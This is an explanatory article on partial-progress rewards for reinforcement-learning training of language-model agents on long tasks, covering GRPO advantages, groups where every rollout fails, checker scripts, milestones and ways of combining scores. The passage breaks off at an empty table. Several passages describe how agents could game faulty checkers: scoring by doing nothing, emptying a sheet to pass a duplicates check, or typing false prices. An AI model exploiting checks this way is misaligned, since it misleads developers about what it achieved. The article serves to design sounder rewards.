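# Rewarding partial progress when training AI agents on long tasks

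## What are partial-progress rewards, and why are they used?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving the result a score called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use it to train agents, which are language models that act repeatedly in an environment, such as a web browser, code repository or office application, and receive its response before acting again. Zhang (2026) dates this shift to 2024 in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field.

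The simplest reward for an agent is the outcome reward, given once at the end of the task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A partial-progress reward is any reward for getting part of the way, such as reaching an intermediate stage or passing some of the tests. Developers use these rewards because agents usually fail at long tasks early in training, and with one widely used training algorithm, an agent learns nothing from a set of attempts that all scored 0.

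### An agent, a workbook and six steps

Take an agent whose task is to repair a company's sales workbook. A complete repair has six steps, and a short program can check each one:

1. Turn dates stored as text into real dates.
2. Delete duplicate rows.
3. Convert every amount to euros.
4. Repair the broken formula that looks up each product's category.
5. Rebuild the table of monthly totals.
6. Save the workbook under the required file name.

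The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A turn consists of the model's written reasoning, one action, and the response to that action. For example, the agent might run a command that removes duplicate rows, and the spreadsheet program might return the number of rows it removed. A rollout is the full sequence of turns in one attempt at the task. Because actions are sampled from the policy's probabilities, two rollouts on the same workbook will usually differ.

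In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a browser agent on this pattern. A rollout ends when the agent calls a "done" tool, runs out of steps or hits an environment failure, and a rule or a judge model decides only then whether the task succeeded. The agent can take many turns before that decision. Zhang puts agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns, and the software-repair rollouts that Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected for *When Every Rollout Fails* averaged 83.7 turns.

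Suppose an agent completes five steps over forty turns and then saves the file under the wrong name at turn 41. The outcome reward is 0, which doesn't show which actions helped and which hurt. This is the credit-assignment problem. In Zhang's illustration, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Successful rollouts have the same problem. A rollout that wandered for twenty turns before repairing the workbook still receives a reward of 1, and the wandering is rewarded along with the repair.

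### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A training algorithm needs something to compare a reward with. The advantage of a rollout is how much better it did than some baseline. Where the advantage is positive, training raises the probability of the rollout's actions, and where it is negative, training lowers it. Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) get the baseline from a second model that learns to predict the reward. Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, does without that second model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the saving in memory among its attractions. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts on the same task and scores each one against the others:

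$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the basic form for agents, every turn of the rollout receives the same $A_i$.

If eight rollouts attempt the workbook and two succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

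*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives a shortcut for pass/fail groups that confirms the figure. The advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, here √3. With only one success it would be √7, about 2.65, and the seven failures would get −0.38 each, whether they went wrong at the file name or never opened the workbook. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, a study of agents on long command-line tasks, criticize single-success groups in general because the update does not distinguish a near miss from a rollout that got nowhere.

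### When every rollout fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so all eight advantages are zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, even if a human reader might find its failures instructive. A group of eight successes also gives zeros, but Hou and colleagues point out that it already contains the desired behaviour.

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). For groups of eight, that is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Hu and colleagues calculate that using sixteen rollouts per task at p = 0.05 doubles the compute but still leaves 44% of groups without a success.

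Success rates this low are ordinary at the start of training on long tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, solved 3.2% of Hu and colleagues' environments in single attempts before any training on them. If every environment were equally hard, 77% of groups of eight attempts at the same environment would fail entirely. Since some are harder than others, the true share is higher.

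Much of the difficulty comes from the task's length, because the chances of success at each step multiply. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) models a task as a chain in which the agent must get every step right with no turns to spare. Under this model, if the agent has a 50% chance at each of the workbook's six steps, one rollout in 64 succeeds, and the first success takes between eight and nine groups of eight rollouts on average. With a 30% chance at each step, it takes about 172 groups. These averages assume that the policy stays fixed, and groups in which every rollout fails don't change it.

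Training as a whole need not stall, because other tasks may produce groups with both successes and failures, and even an occasional lucky success gives the model something to learn from. Hou and colleagues selected 1,771 hard software tasks on which their starting model succeeded 0.2% of the time, and plain GRPO with outcome rewards still raised that to 6.4%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that such failures harm training, since a worse model will fail more groups whatever made it worse. Hu and colleagues note that PPO has a milder version of the same problem, because a value model trained on almost nothing but zeros yields advantages close to zero.

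Next, suppose we score the eight failures by the number of steps each one completed, and the counts are 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

| Rollout | Steps completed | Outcome reward | Advantage from outcome | Advantage from steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
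| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |

The group now produces an update. Scoring by steps or by sixths of the task gives the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The division also means that rollout 1, which failed, gets a larger push (+2.00) than either success got in the mixed group (+1.73). In an all-failed group the partial score is the entire objective, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Every turn of rollout 1 receives +2.00, including the one that saved the file under the wrong name. A partial score at the end of the rollout therefore makes it possible to compare failed rollouts, but it doesn't improve credit assignment within each rollout.

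Real groups behave much like the invented one. Hu and colleagues ran groups of eight on twelve versions of a data-warehouse repair, once with an untrained model and once with a trained one. All 192 rollouts scored 0 on outcome, so all 24 groups were empty. A progress score that compared the agent's files with the known correct ones varied within every group, from 0.05 up to 1. In the case that reached 1, the agent had built the complete warehouse but never submitted it.

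Partial credit is one of several remedies. Some developers discard groups of rollouts that all failed and sample again, and others choose easier tasks. Hou and colleagues take a failed rollout, have a stronger model write a short stretch from some point in the middle, let the policy continue from there, and train the policy on the stretches that lead to success. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% with this method, compared with 15.9% with GRPO alone.

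### What to measure, when to pay, and how to combine

There are several kinds of partial score. A milestone reward gives credit when a checkable intermediate event occurs, such as the disappearance of the last duplicate row. A state check is a program that inspects files, databases or application state to decide whether a condition holds, as the six workbook checks do. A pass-rate reward is the fraction of a task's tests that the submitted code passes, though Hu and colleagues object that it measures only what the final tests check. A checklist reward adds up several yes/no or graded items, and is called a rubric when a person or a model judges them. A progress estimator is a trained model that predicts how much of a task is complete. These labels overlap, since the workbook's six state checks become a checklist if one adds them up at the end, and milestones if one rewards each as it happens.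 It is easier to describe a particular reward by what it measures, when it is given, and how it is combined with the score for success.

The credit a failed rollout gets depends heavily on how progress is measured. In an example from Hou and colleagues, an agent had to fix a division-by-zero error in a Python library. Its patch passed 471 existing regression tests and one of the two tests written for the bug, but its outcome reward was 0. If the reward were the pass rate over all 473 tests, the patch would score 99.8%, but an agent that changed nothing would presumably score 99.6%, because regression tests check that old behaviour still works. Counting only the two new tests gives 50% for the patch and 0% for no change. Where no tests exist, progress can be measured against a reference solution. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) compares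 the intermediate results in a model's reasoning with those in a reference, so segments of the reasoning can earn credit even on problems that no attempt solves.

An agent that completes five workbook steps can receive a partial-progress reward of 5/6 at the end, or 1/6 at each turn that completes a step. The total is the same, but rewarding individual turns lets training give each turn its return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that turn to the end of the rollout. The turn that chose the wrong file name then gets nothing, while the first turn gets the full 5/6. *T1* (2026) describes a terminal agent whose reward, a count of tests passed, arrives once at the end, and a learned value function spreads the credit back to earlier turns. *SWE-MILE* (2026) instead rewards a coding agent at each step for the change in a progress score. This design is related to potential-based shaping, which leaves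 the best policy unchanged under certain conditions.

There is some evidence that the timing of rewards matters in its own right. *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, it finds a benefit from crediting progress to the turn where it occurs, but none from adding the same progress to whole-rollout scores. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of normalising the same turn-by-turn rewards. The version that compared each turn with the same turn in other rollouts solved 11% of the 18 test tasks within five tries, and the version that pooled all turns solved 6%, a difference of one task.

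Hu and colleagues add partial progress to the success reward, so a rollout earns 1 for passing plus a quarter of its final progress score. On the workbook, a full repair would earn 1.25 and five steps out of six about 0.21, so no failed rollout can outscore a successful one. Another option is a gate that gives the extra score only to successful rollouts. *LongTraceRL* (2026) reports on models that answer questions over long contexts, where only correct answers receive a rubric score. This beat giving the rubric score to every rollout, with average results of 59.0 against 57.1. But the gate only helps rank successes against each other. If it were applied to the eight failed workbook rollouts, none would qualify for the bonus and all the advantages would return to zero. Yang, Cai and colleagues instead use their extra score only in groups where every rollout failed.

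Any scores that differ within a group will produce a non-zero update, but that update can make the model worse. Yang, Cai and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Their baseline, which had no added signal, reached 86.7% success. Adding a score for reaching situations new to the rollout, in groups where every rollout failed, raised success to 92.2%. Replacing that score with random or shuffled scores lowered success to between 74.2% and 83.6%, below the baseline. In the *LongTraceRL* experiment, the ungated rubric produced a higher combined reward during training and a lower outcome reward.

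Such a failure may also be hard to notice. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-horizon agents, warn that training and evaluation signals may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. The workbook's second step has a trap of this sort. An agent that deletes every row leaves no duplicates, so a careless check would reward it. Anyone using a partial-progress reward therefore has to ask whether its ranking of failed attempts leads towards success.

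## Where do milestones and checklist items come from?

The sales workbook came with six ready-made checks, but real tasks rarely come with any, so someone has to produce the items before a failed rollout can earn credit for them. Developers can compare the agent's changes with a reference solution, extract milestones from its own rollouts, have a language model write a list of items, or write scripts that inspect what the agent leaves behind. A trained progress estimator needs no explicit items, but the credit then depends entirely on the model's judgement.

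Items from any of these sources can reward something that isn't progress, fail to credit a valid method their author didn't think of, or describe one particular solution instead of the goal.

### Scripts that inspect the finished work

To check the workbook's first step, a script would open the saved file and test whether every cell in the date column holds a date rather than text. Such scripts need little compute and give the same result every time, but they take a lot of work to write. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CUA-GYM* that an expert needs hours to build a single computer-use task by hand, including its instruction, starting state and reward script.

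Wang and colleagues used coding agents to produce 32,112 tasks in 110 environments (16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications). For each task, one agent writes code that builds a starting state and a reference state in which the task is complete. A second agent writes the reward script, which awards points for parts of the task and adds them up to a score between 0 and 1. The second agent can inspect both states but can't see the first agent's code. They separated the two jobs because an agent that does both tends to write a script that re-checks its own construction steps.

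An orchestrating agent then runs the script on both states. The pipeline accepts the task only if the starting state scores exactly 0.0 and the reference state exactly 1.0. The script must also avoid a list of forbidden patterns, such as giving points merely because a file exists. If the agents can't meet these conditions within five rounds of revision, the pipeline drops the task.

### Does the check pass before the agent acts?

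The starting state scores 0.0 so that agents aren't rewarded for doing nothing. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

If the sales workbook happened to contain no duplicate rows, the duplicates check would pass from the start, and an idle agent would score 1/6. When every rollout in a GRPO group receives this point, it has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it. The point does affect training when some rollouts lose it. An agent that converts the amounts to euros but accidentally pastes a few rows twice scores 1/6, the same as the idle agent. An agent that makes the same mistake and completes nothing scores 0, so training on these scores would favour leaving the workbook alone over a clumsy attempt.

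Some published checks pass before the agent does anything. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in MuseScore, a program for writing sheet music, in which the agent arranges a piano solo for piano quartet. It lists nine representative checks, two of which pass at the start because they only require that the original file still exists and that the score still has four measures in 4/4 time. OpenComputer's reward is the fraction of checks passed, so if these nine were the full list, an agent that did nothing would score 22%.

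In Wei and colleagues' evaluation, a small model called EvoCUA-8B fully completed 10.9% of tasks and had an average reward of 38.1%, so its failed rollouts earned about 31% of the available credit on average. Some of that credit may come from checks that already passed before the agent acted. One can't tell how much without running the same checks on the starting states.

Checks that already pass before the agent acts are still useful as guards. For example, checking that the genuine rows remain would catch an agent that removes the duplicates by deleting everything. It is difficult to make such a check take credit away from a destructive agent without giving any to an agent that does nothing.

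Rana and Ivanov handle two versions of this problem in ERP-Bench, their benchmark of 300 tasks in Odoo, a business application that stores orders, stock and invoices. In some tasks the agent has to repair a broken supply plan while changing as little as possible, so an untouched plan would look ideal on that measure. Other tasks require the agent to accept or reject incoming orders. For both kinds, the checker sets the whole score to 0 if the agent leaves the broken plan or the relevant records as they were. An agent that did nothing scored 0 on all 300 tasks.

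CUA-Gym's test can miss items that the starting state already satisfies, because its rule applies to the total score and some scripts return 0.0 early when a required file doesn't exist. If the workbook's script first looks for a file with the required name, the starting state would score 0.0 however many of the other checks it already passed. An agent could then get credit for all of those checks by saving the untouched workbook under the new name. To find such items, a developer can put the unmodified content in the required place and run each item on it separately.

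### What two test states leave open

Most failed rollouts end somewhere between the starting state and the reference, and neither test covers that ground. One of Wang and colleagues' published tasks gives an agent a column of employee IDs. It must use the spreadsheet's TEXT function to pad them to five digits, so that 42 becomes 00042. The script awards 0.4 for the right formula in the first cell, 0.3 for the right formula in the other four, and 0.3 for references to the correct cells in column A. Working through its code gives these scores:

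| Formula in the first cell, with matching formulas below | Result for ID 42 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `=TEXT(A2,"00000")` | 00042, correct | 1.0 |
| `=TEXT(A2,"000000")` | 000042, wrong | 1.0 |
| `=TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5))` | 00042, correct | 0.3 |
| `=A2` | 42, wrong | 0.3 |
| None | Empty | 0.0 |

The script searches each formula for a run of five zeros. Six zeros contain such a run, so a formula with the wrong padding gets full marks. The REPT formula is correct, but it generates the five zeros instead of containing them as text, so it scores no higher than copying the raw ID. Both errors are consistent with a score of 0.0 at the start and 1.0 on the reference.

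Another published script contains items that may describe only one possible solution. The agent has to read poll results in an imitation of Slack and build a five-slide presentation whose last slide is a "Q2 roadmap commitment". The script checks that slide for three particular features, but the instruction doesn't specify which features to commit to. The check is fair only if the Slack channel shows which features to choose.

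Two later filters caught some of these faults. First, a panel of language models reviewed each task and rejected about 3,100. Next, a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task several times, and a vision model judged the final screenshots. If the vision model disagreed too much with the script, the script went back for revision. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks, mostly because the strong model never solved them or solved them too easily. Together the filters discarded about 12% of the tasks that had already passed on both test states. They could catch a faulty item only if a reviewer noticed it or the strong model's attempts happened to expose it.

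The scripts that remain are good enough to train on. Wang and colleagues used them to raise a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The gain came from reinforcement learning, since the model scored only about 53% after a preliminary round of imitating successful rollouts. The comparison doesn't show how much partial credit helped and how much the large number of checkable tasks did.

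Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a script that checks only the final state can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that recreates the same result. An agent that deletes the sales workbook and rebuilds it from memory passes if the cells match.

### How often are the scripts wrong?

Wei and colleagues had a coding agent write inspection commands for 33 desktop applications, an average of 17.7 per application. The commands read whatever source is most reliable, such as the application's own database, a browser's debugging interface or the saved file. The agent tested them against the live application before anyone used them to score a rollout. A typical task combines about seven checks built on these commands.

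Errors remained, so Wei and colleagues added a repair procedure. A strong agent attempts a set of fairly easy tasks, and the system freezes the final state of each attempt. A language model then judges every item independently, using the screenshots and actions. When the model and the script disagree, a comparison step decides whether the agent or the script was at fault. If it was the script, the system may revise the checking code or its documentation, but not the task or the recorded attempt.

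The procedure found disagreements in 159 of 450 attempts. It attributed 76 of them, or 17% of all attempts, to errors in the checker scripts that remained after the ordinary software tests had passed. It repaired 68 of the 76 within three rounds of revision.

One error came from a task in darktable, a photo-management program, where an agent had to import three images, tag each one and set their star ratings. The agent did everything correctly, but the script passed only six of ten items because it looked for the tags in the wrong database file and counted the resulting query error as the agent's failure. In training, an item that fails for every rollout would cancel out of the advantages, as a free point does. The agent would get no encouragement to add tags, and no rollout could reach a full score.

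Human annotators also judged 120 completed attempts. The scripts agreed with the humans' overall verdicts 85.2% of the time before the repairs and 94.1% afterwards. The language-model judge agreed on 95 of the 120, or 79%. In one example, an agent types "alpha beta" into a single spreadsheet cell when the task requires the two words in adjacent cells. This looks nearly the same as the correct result in a screenshot, but a script reads the cells directly.

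A judge can help repair scripts even if it is less accurate than they are and often wrong, because it only has to flag places worth checking. But the procedure can't find an error that both the script and the judge make, and it depends on the comparison step to identify correctly which of them is wrong.

For partial credit, the accuracy of each item matters more than that of the overall verdict, because a wrong item changes a failed rollout's score even though the rollout still counts as failed. The annotators agreed with the repaired scripts on 97.3% of items and with the judge on 92.2%. With seven items per task and independent errors, the scripts would get at least one item wrong on about 17% of tasks, and the judge on about 43%. Errors probably cluster within tasks, as the four darktable mistakes did, so fewer tasks would be affected but their scores would be further off.

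Agreement on items also doesn't show whether the items cover every requirement. In the MuseScore task, the agent has to write specific notes for the viola and cello. The representative checks require at least 52 notes in the score, which is the correct total, but none of them tests the pitches, so an agent could write the wrong tune and still pass them.

Scripts can't check every requirement. Wei and colleagues left 17 generated tasks out of the benchmark because each had at least one item that they couldn't check reliably by program. For example, a script can find the boxes and the arrow in a diagram but may be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes.

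### When the task and its checker drift apart

The instruction, the starting state, the reference solution and the checker must agree on what counts as success. If separate people or agents write them, they can describe slightly different tasks, a problem that Rana and Ivanov call artifact drift.

In one of CUA-Gym's published examples, the instruction and the scoring script appear to expect different file names. The instruction tells the agent to extract expenses from a PDF and create a workbook called `global_expenses.xlsx`, but the reference solution saves its workbook under the task's internal ID, which the instruction never mentions. The pipeline accepts a task only if the reference solution scores 1.0, so the script must look for a file named after the internal ID. Unless it also looks for `global_expenses.xlsx`, an agent that follows the instruction exactly gets no reward.

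Rana and Ivanov generate each task and its checks from a single specification. A domain expert describes a business workflow, and an engineer turns it into a constraint program, which lists the decisions to make, the rules they must obey and the quantity to minimise or maximise. Software then fills in random quantities, prices and deadlines, and a solver either finds a provably best plan or rejects the combination as unworkable. From each solved case, the system generates the instruction, starting database, reference solution and checks.

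In one of the easy tasks, four customers order 32 sound-absorbing panels and the warehouse holds 27. One supplier would sell the missing five, but at a price that would push the profit margin below the company's 28.7% minimum. Two others would deliver too late. The remaining supplier sells at least eleven at a time, so the reference plan buys eleven. The same specification produced both this task and the checks on deadlines, margin, stock and supplier minimums, so the checker can't enforce a margin different from the one in the instruction.

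Most of the work comes at the beginning. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and reviews, which yielded 29 workflow patterns and then 300 tasks. That is about eight minutes of practitioner time per task, not counting the engineers' work. Rana and Ivanov contrast this with TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace whose 175 tasks took roughly 3,000 hours, or about 17 hours each. Generating the 300 tasks took about eleven minutes of computing, and the reference solutions earned full marks on every task when replayed.

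A single specification can still be wrong. If the expert forgets a business rule, it will be missing from the instruction, the reference and the checker, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. The approach also covers only work that leaves a record in the database, so it would miss a persuasive phone call to a supplier.

A checker also must not rely on evidence the agent can falsify. Odoo lets the agent type the price on its own purchase orders, so a script that added up those prices would reward typing small numbers. ERP-Bench instead calculates spending from the suppliers' price lists and treats a false price as a broken rule. In 16,159 attempts, no agent obeyed all the rules and also beat the solver's best plan, which would have revealed a loophole in the checker. But these attempts were evaluations of finished models, and training is a harder test because it rewards the agent for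 every loophole it finds.

### Comparing the agent's changes with a reference solution

The checks so far test the state the agent ended up in, but milestones can also be based on the changes it made. A write operation is any action that alters the environment, such as editing a cell, sending a message or placing an order, as opposed to reading or searching. ARE, Meta's platform for building agent environments, compares the agent's write operations with those of a reference solution. Each reference operation the agent matches can then serve as a milestone.

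One reference solution supplies the whole list of items, so the developer needn't write a separate test for each. Comparing the agent's write operations with those in the reference solution can also catch side effects that don't show in the final state. If the agent emails a customer by mistake and then deletes the message from the sent folder, the mailbox may look right, but the list of write operations still contains the email.

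Its weakness is that many tasks have more than one good solution. On the workbook, one agent might convert 400 amounts to euros in a single bulk edit, another might edit 400 cells, and a third might add a formula column and copy the results back. A comparison against the bulk edit would miss the other two unless it first reduced all three to the same net change. Similarly, the reference plan for the panel order serves two customers from stock and buys eleven panels for the other two, but the agent could divide stock and purchases differently and still follow the rules. ERP-Bench allows for this by checking whether the plan follows the rules and what it costs in total, not how it allocates the panels.

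A developer can avoid the problem by writing tasks so tightly that only one solution exists. According to τ²-bench, as quoted by Rana and Ivanov, its predecessor τ-bench relied on carefully written instructions to ensure "a single, solvable path". This makes the checker more accurate but the tasks less varied, and it gives the agent no practice in choosing between acceptable plans.

CUA-Gym's imitation web applications report the difference between the initial state and the current one, field by field, and reward scripts test that difference. A form gets the same credit whatever sequence of clicks filled it in, but an action that the agent later reverses doesn't show up in the comparison. The comparison also ignores fields that change when the agent only looks at something, such as the time of the last visit, and it marks a whole list as changed if any entry differs.

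### Milestones mined from the agent's own rollouts

Developers can also use rollouts to identify which intermediate events matter. MileGPO, a training method, looks for milestones in successful rollouts and traps in failed ones, and gives more weight to those that prove reliable. On the workbook, it might find that successful rollouts inspect the date column before changing it, or that rollouts tend to fail when they sort one column without the others.

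Mining milestones from rollouts saves the expert's time and can find useful habits that a final-state script would never reward. It requires enough successful and failed rollouts, and a reliable way to tell which succeeded. If the final check wrongly accepts some failures, the mined milestones will include whatever those failures had in common.

The weighting matters because coincidences are easy to find in small samples. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two successes, and an irrelevant event, such as opening the help menu, occurs in half of all rollouts. The chance that it appears in both successes and in at most one of the six failures is 1/4 × 7/64, or about 2.7%. Among a hundred such events, roughly three would look like excellent milestones. Pooling rollouts from many groups reduces the problem, provided that the policy hasn't changed much between them.

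A second difficulty, which more rollouts don't remove, is that an event can accompany success without causing it. Competent attempts on the workbook may end with a tidy summary message, but the message doesn't repair the formula. If training rewards the message, the policy will write more of them. Mined milestones also describe routes the policy already takes, so they provide little information about a better method it has never tried.

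Mining milestones from rollouts works least well on the tasks that most need partial credit. When every rollout on a task fails, there are no successes to mine, so the milestones have to come from earlier training, similar tasks or a stronger model. Failures alone can suggest actions to avoid, but an action that appears in every failure may be a necessary step on a hard task.

### Items written by a language model

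Language models also wrote the scripts in CUA-Gym and OpenComputer, but a computer runs them. A language model can instead write items in plain words, and a judge model then decides whether each rollout meets them. This option takes the least work for the developer and can assess qualities that no script can measure, which is why rubrics are common for research reports. However, it requires more judging later. With seven items and eight rollouts per group, the judge must give 56 verdicts, although one call can cover several.

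If the model writes its checklist items from the task description alone, many of them will be useless for training. "The agent opened the workbook" is true of nearly every rollout, so it doesn't help rank them. DRACO, another training method, addresses this by generating rubrics from a group of rollouts and keeping the rubrics that distinguish between those rollouts.

An item can separate rollouts by something unrelated to success. Suppose all eight attempts at the workbook fail, and four of them cleaned the data with a Python script while the other four used the menus. If "uses a script" were the only item, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the first four would receive an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training would push just as hard towards scripts even if they had nothing to do with success. Updates unrelated to success can do damage, as happened with Yang,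 Cai and colleagues' random scores.

Items written from rollouts can also include requirements that aren't part of the task. If the best of the eight attempts rebuilt the monthly totals with a pivot table, the model may write "creates a pivot table" when the task asked only for correct totals. A later rollout that uses ordinary formulas would then lose credit even though its method is valid.

The judge also makes errors. Wei and colleagues measured 92.2% item accuracy for a judge that could request more screenshots when it was unsure. It used the same item lists as the scripts, so vague wording wasn't the main cause of its errors. Wang and colleagues also point to ZeroGUI, which trained computer-use agents on a vision model's verdicts and found that false successes destabilised training.

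A group with both successful and failed rollouts allows a partial test of a written item. An item should not be used to rank rollouts if failed ones pass it as often as successful ones. This test is impossible when every rollout in the group failed, so an item used there should first have distinguished successes from failures on other rollouts.

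## How are many checks combined into one reward?

A combination rule turns the results of all the checks on a rollout into one reward. The rule determines how much reward a rollout gets when it nearly succeeds, and can also determine whether training favours a policy that sometimes finishes the task or one that never does.

One example is the rollout that completed five of the six workbook steps and then saved the file under the wrong name. For each of the $n$ checks, $v_i$ is 1 if check $i$ passes and 0 if it fails, and $w_i$ is the check's weight. $S$ is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is 1 if every critical check passes and 0 otherwise.

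| Rule | Formula | Score for this rollout |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | $S$ | 0 |
| Plain fraction | $\frac{1}{n}\sum v_i$ | 0.83 |
| Weighted sum (file name weighs 5, other steps 1 each) | $\sum w_i v_i / \sum w_i$ | 0.50 |
| Critical item (the file name) | $G \cdot \sum w_i v_i / \sum w_i$ | 0 |
| Fraction plus success bonus b | $\frac{1}{n}\sum v_i + b \cdot S$ | 0.83 |

### Fractions, weights and penalties

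Developers sometimes have a graded score but choose not to train on it. *VH-GPO* (2026) trains a shopping agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the requested attributes, options and price. The paper uses this score only for evaluation and gives a training reward of 10 for a perfect score and 0 otherwise.

OpenComputer uses the fraction of checks passed, which treats the checks as independent, but one step often depends on another. If the agent never converts the amounts to euros, a careless check might still pass the table of monthly totals because it has the right rows and headings. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, items can have prerequisites, and an item counts as failed if its prerequisite fails. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) also criticizes weighted sums that ignore these dependencies.

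Developers can give more weight to items that matter more or, in some coding rewards, to tests that are harder. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as personal assistants on 184 tasks across 17 imitation web apps. Each task has 3 to 13 items, whose weights add up to one. The paper reports both the average weighted score and the perfect rate, the share of tasks where every item passed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a weighted score of 81.8% and a perfect rate of 55.4%. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, an open model, had 42.5% and 7.6%.

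The gap between the two numbers is credit for failed tasks. Opus earned 59% of the available credit on the tasks it failed, and Qwen earned 38%. About 82% of Qwen's total score came from failed tasks. If a developer used this score as Qwen's training reward, most of the reward would go to rollouts that didn't complete the task. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), which trains agents on command-line tasks, reports that failures received 50.09% of its training reward across 4,352 rollouts. Of those failures, 48 had passed every check that ran except the final gate.

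Even a plain fraction of correct steps has weights, because a part of the task counts for more when the author divides it into more steps. Suppose one checkpoint has eight steps, six of them correct, and another has two steps, both correct. The fraction of all steps is 0.80. Averaging the two checkpoints' fractions gives 0.875, and counting only complete checkpoints gives 0.50. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, reports all three scores alongside all-or-nothing success.

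A weight can also be negative. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which $v_i$ is 1 when a forbidden behaviour occurs and the total may not leave the range from 0 to 1:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Negative weights help with guard checks, which otherwise give an idle agent credit for doing nothing. Suppose the six workbook steps weigh 1 each and losing genuine rows weighs −3. An agent that empties the sheet and saves it under the right name passes the duplicates and file-name checks but loses the genuine rows, so its score is 2/6 − 3/6 = −1/6, which the formula raises to 0. An idle agent also gets 0. The penalty cancels the destructive agent's credit for the two checks it passed, but clipping gives both agents the same reward even though the destructive one did worse.

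### Critical items and rubric trees

In any weighted sum, easy items can make up for a missed essential one. Developers prevent this by marking some items as mandatory. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, multiplies the weighted fraction by 0 if any mandatory item fails. Its code for single-turn tasks instead subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory item and stops at zero, which gives the same result because the fraction never exceeds 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is slightly more lenient with graded items. A mandatory item scoring below 0.5 sets the reward to 0, as do two that are only partly met, but one partly met item alone does not.

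If the policy hasn't yet learned the critical item, every rollout in a group may miss it, and the gate then gives them all zero, as if there were no partial credit.

A rubric tree applies gates to parts of a task instead of the whole. The leaves are yes/no checks, and each parent combines the scores of its children. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) built such trees for 130 long search tasks, with an average of 50 nodes and a maximum of 603. A parent scores 0 if any critical child scores below 1. Otherwise it scores the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none. In a furniture-shopping task, each of the five requested pieces is a non-critical child, so finding three earns partial credit. The wardrobe's requirements are all critical, so a wardrobe that misses one earns nothing. Some parents are sequential, meaning their children are checked in order and a failure stops the later checks.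 For example, if the agent finds the wrong paper, the judge doesn't check the author's email address.

*CAP* (2026), a benchmark of browser tasks that span several sites, still averages behind critical gates in this way. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, found that it often gave 0 to attempts that had made real progress. In one task, the agent added the requested circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and left a related diagram unchanged. They replaced the rule, for parents with both kinds of children, with

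$$s_{\text{parent}} = \max\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1-\bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{crit}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{non}}$ are the average scores of the critical and non-critical children. Parents with only one kind of child take the plain average. To compare the rules, make the six workbook steps critical and add two non-critical items: leave the other sheets unchanged, and keep the formatting consistent.

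| Rollout | *Mind2Web 2* rule | Gandhi and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
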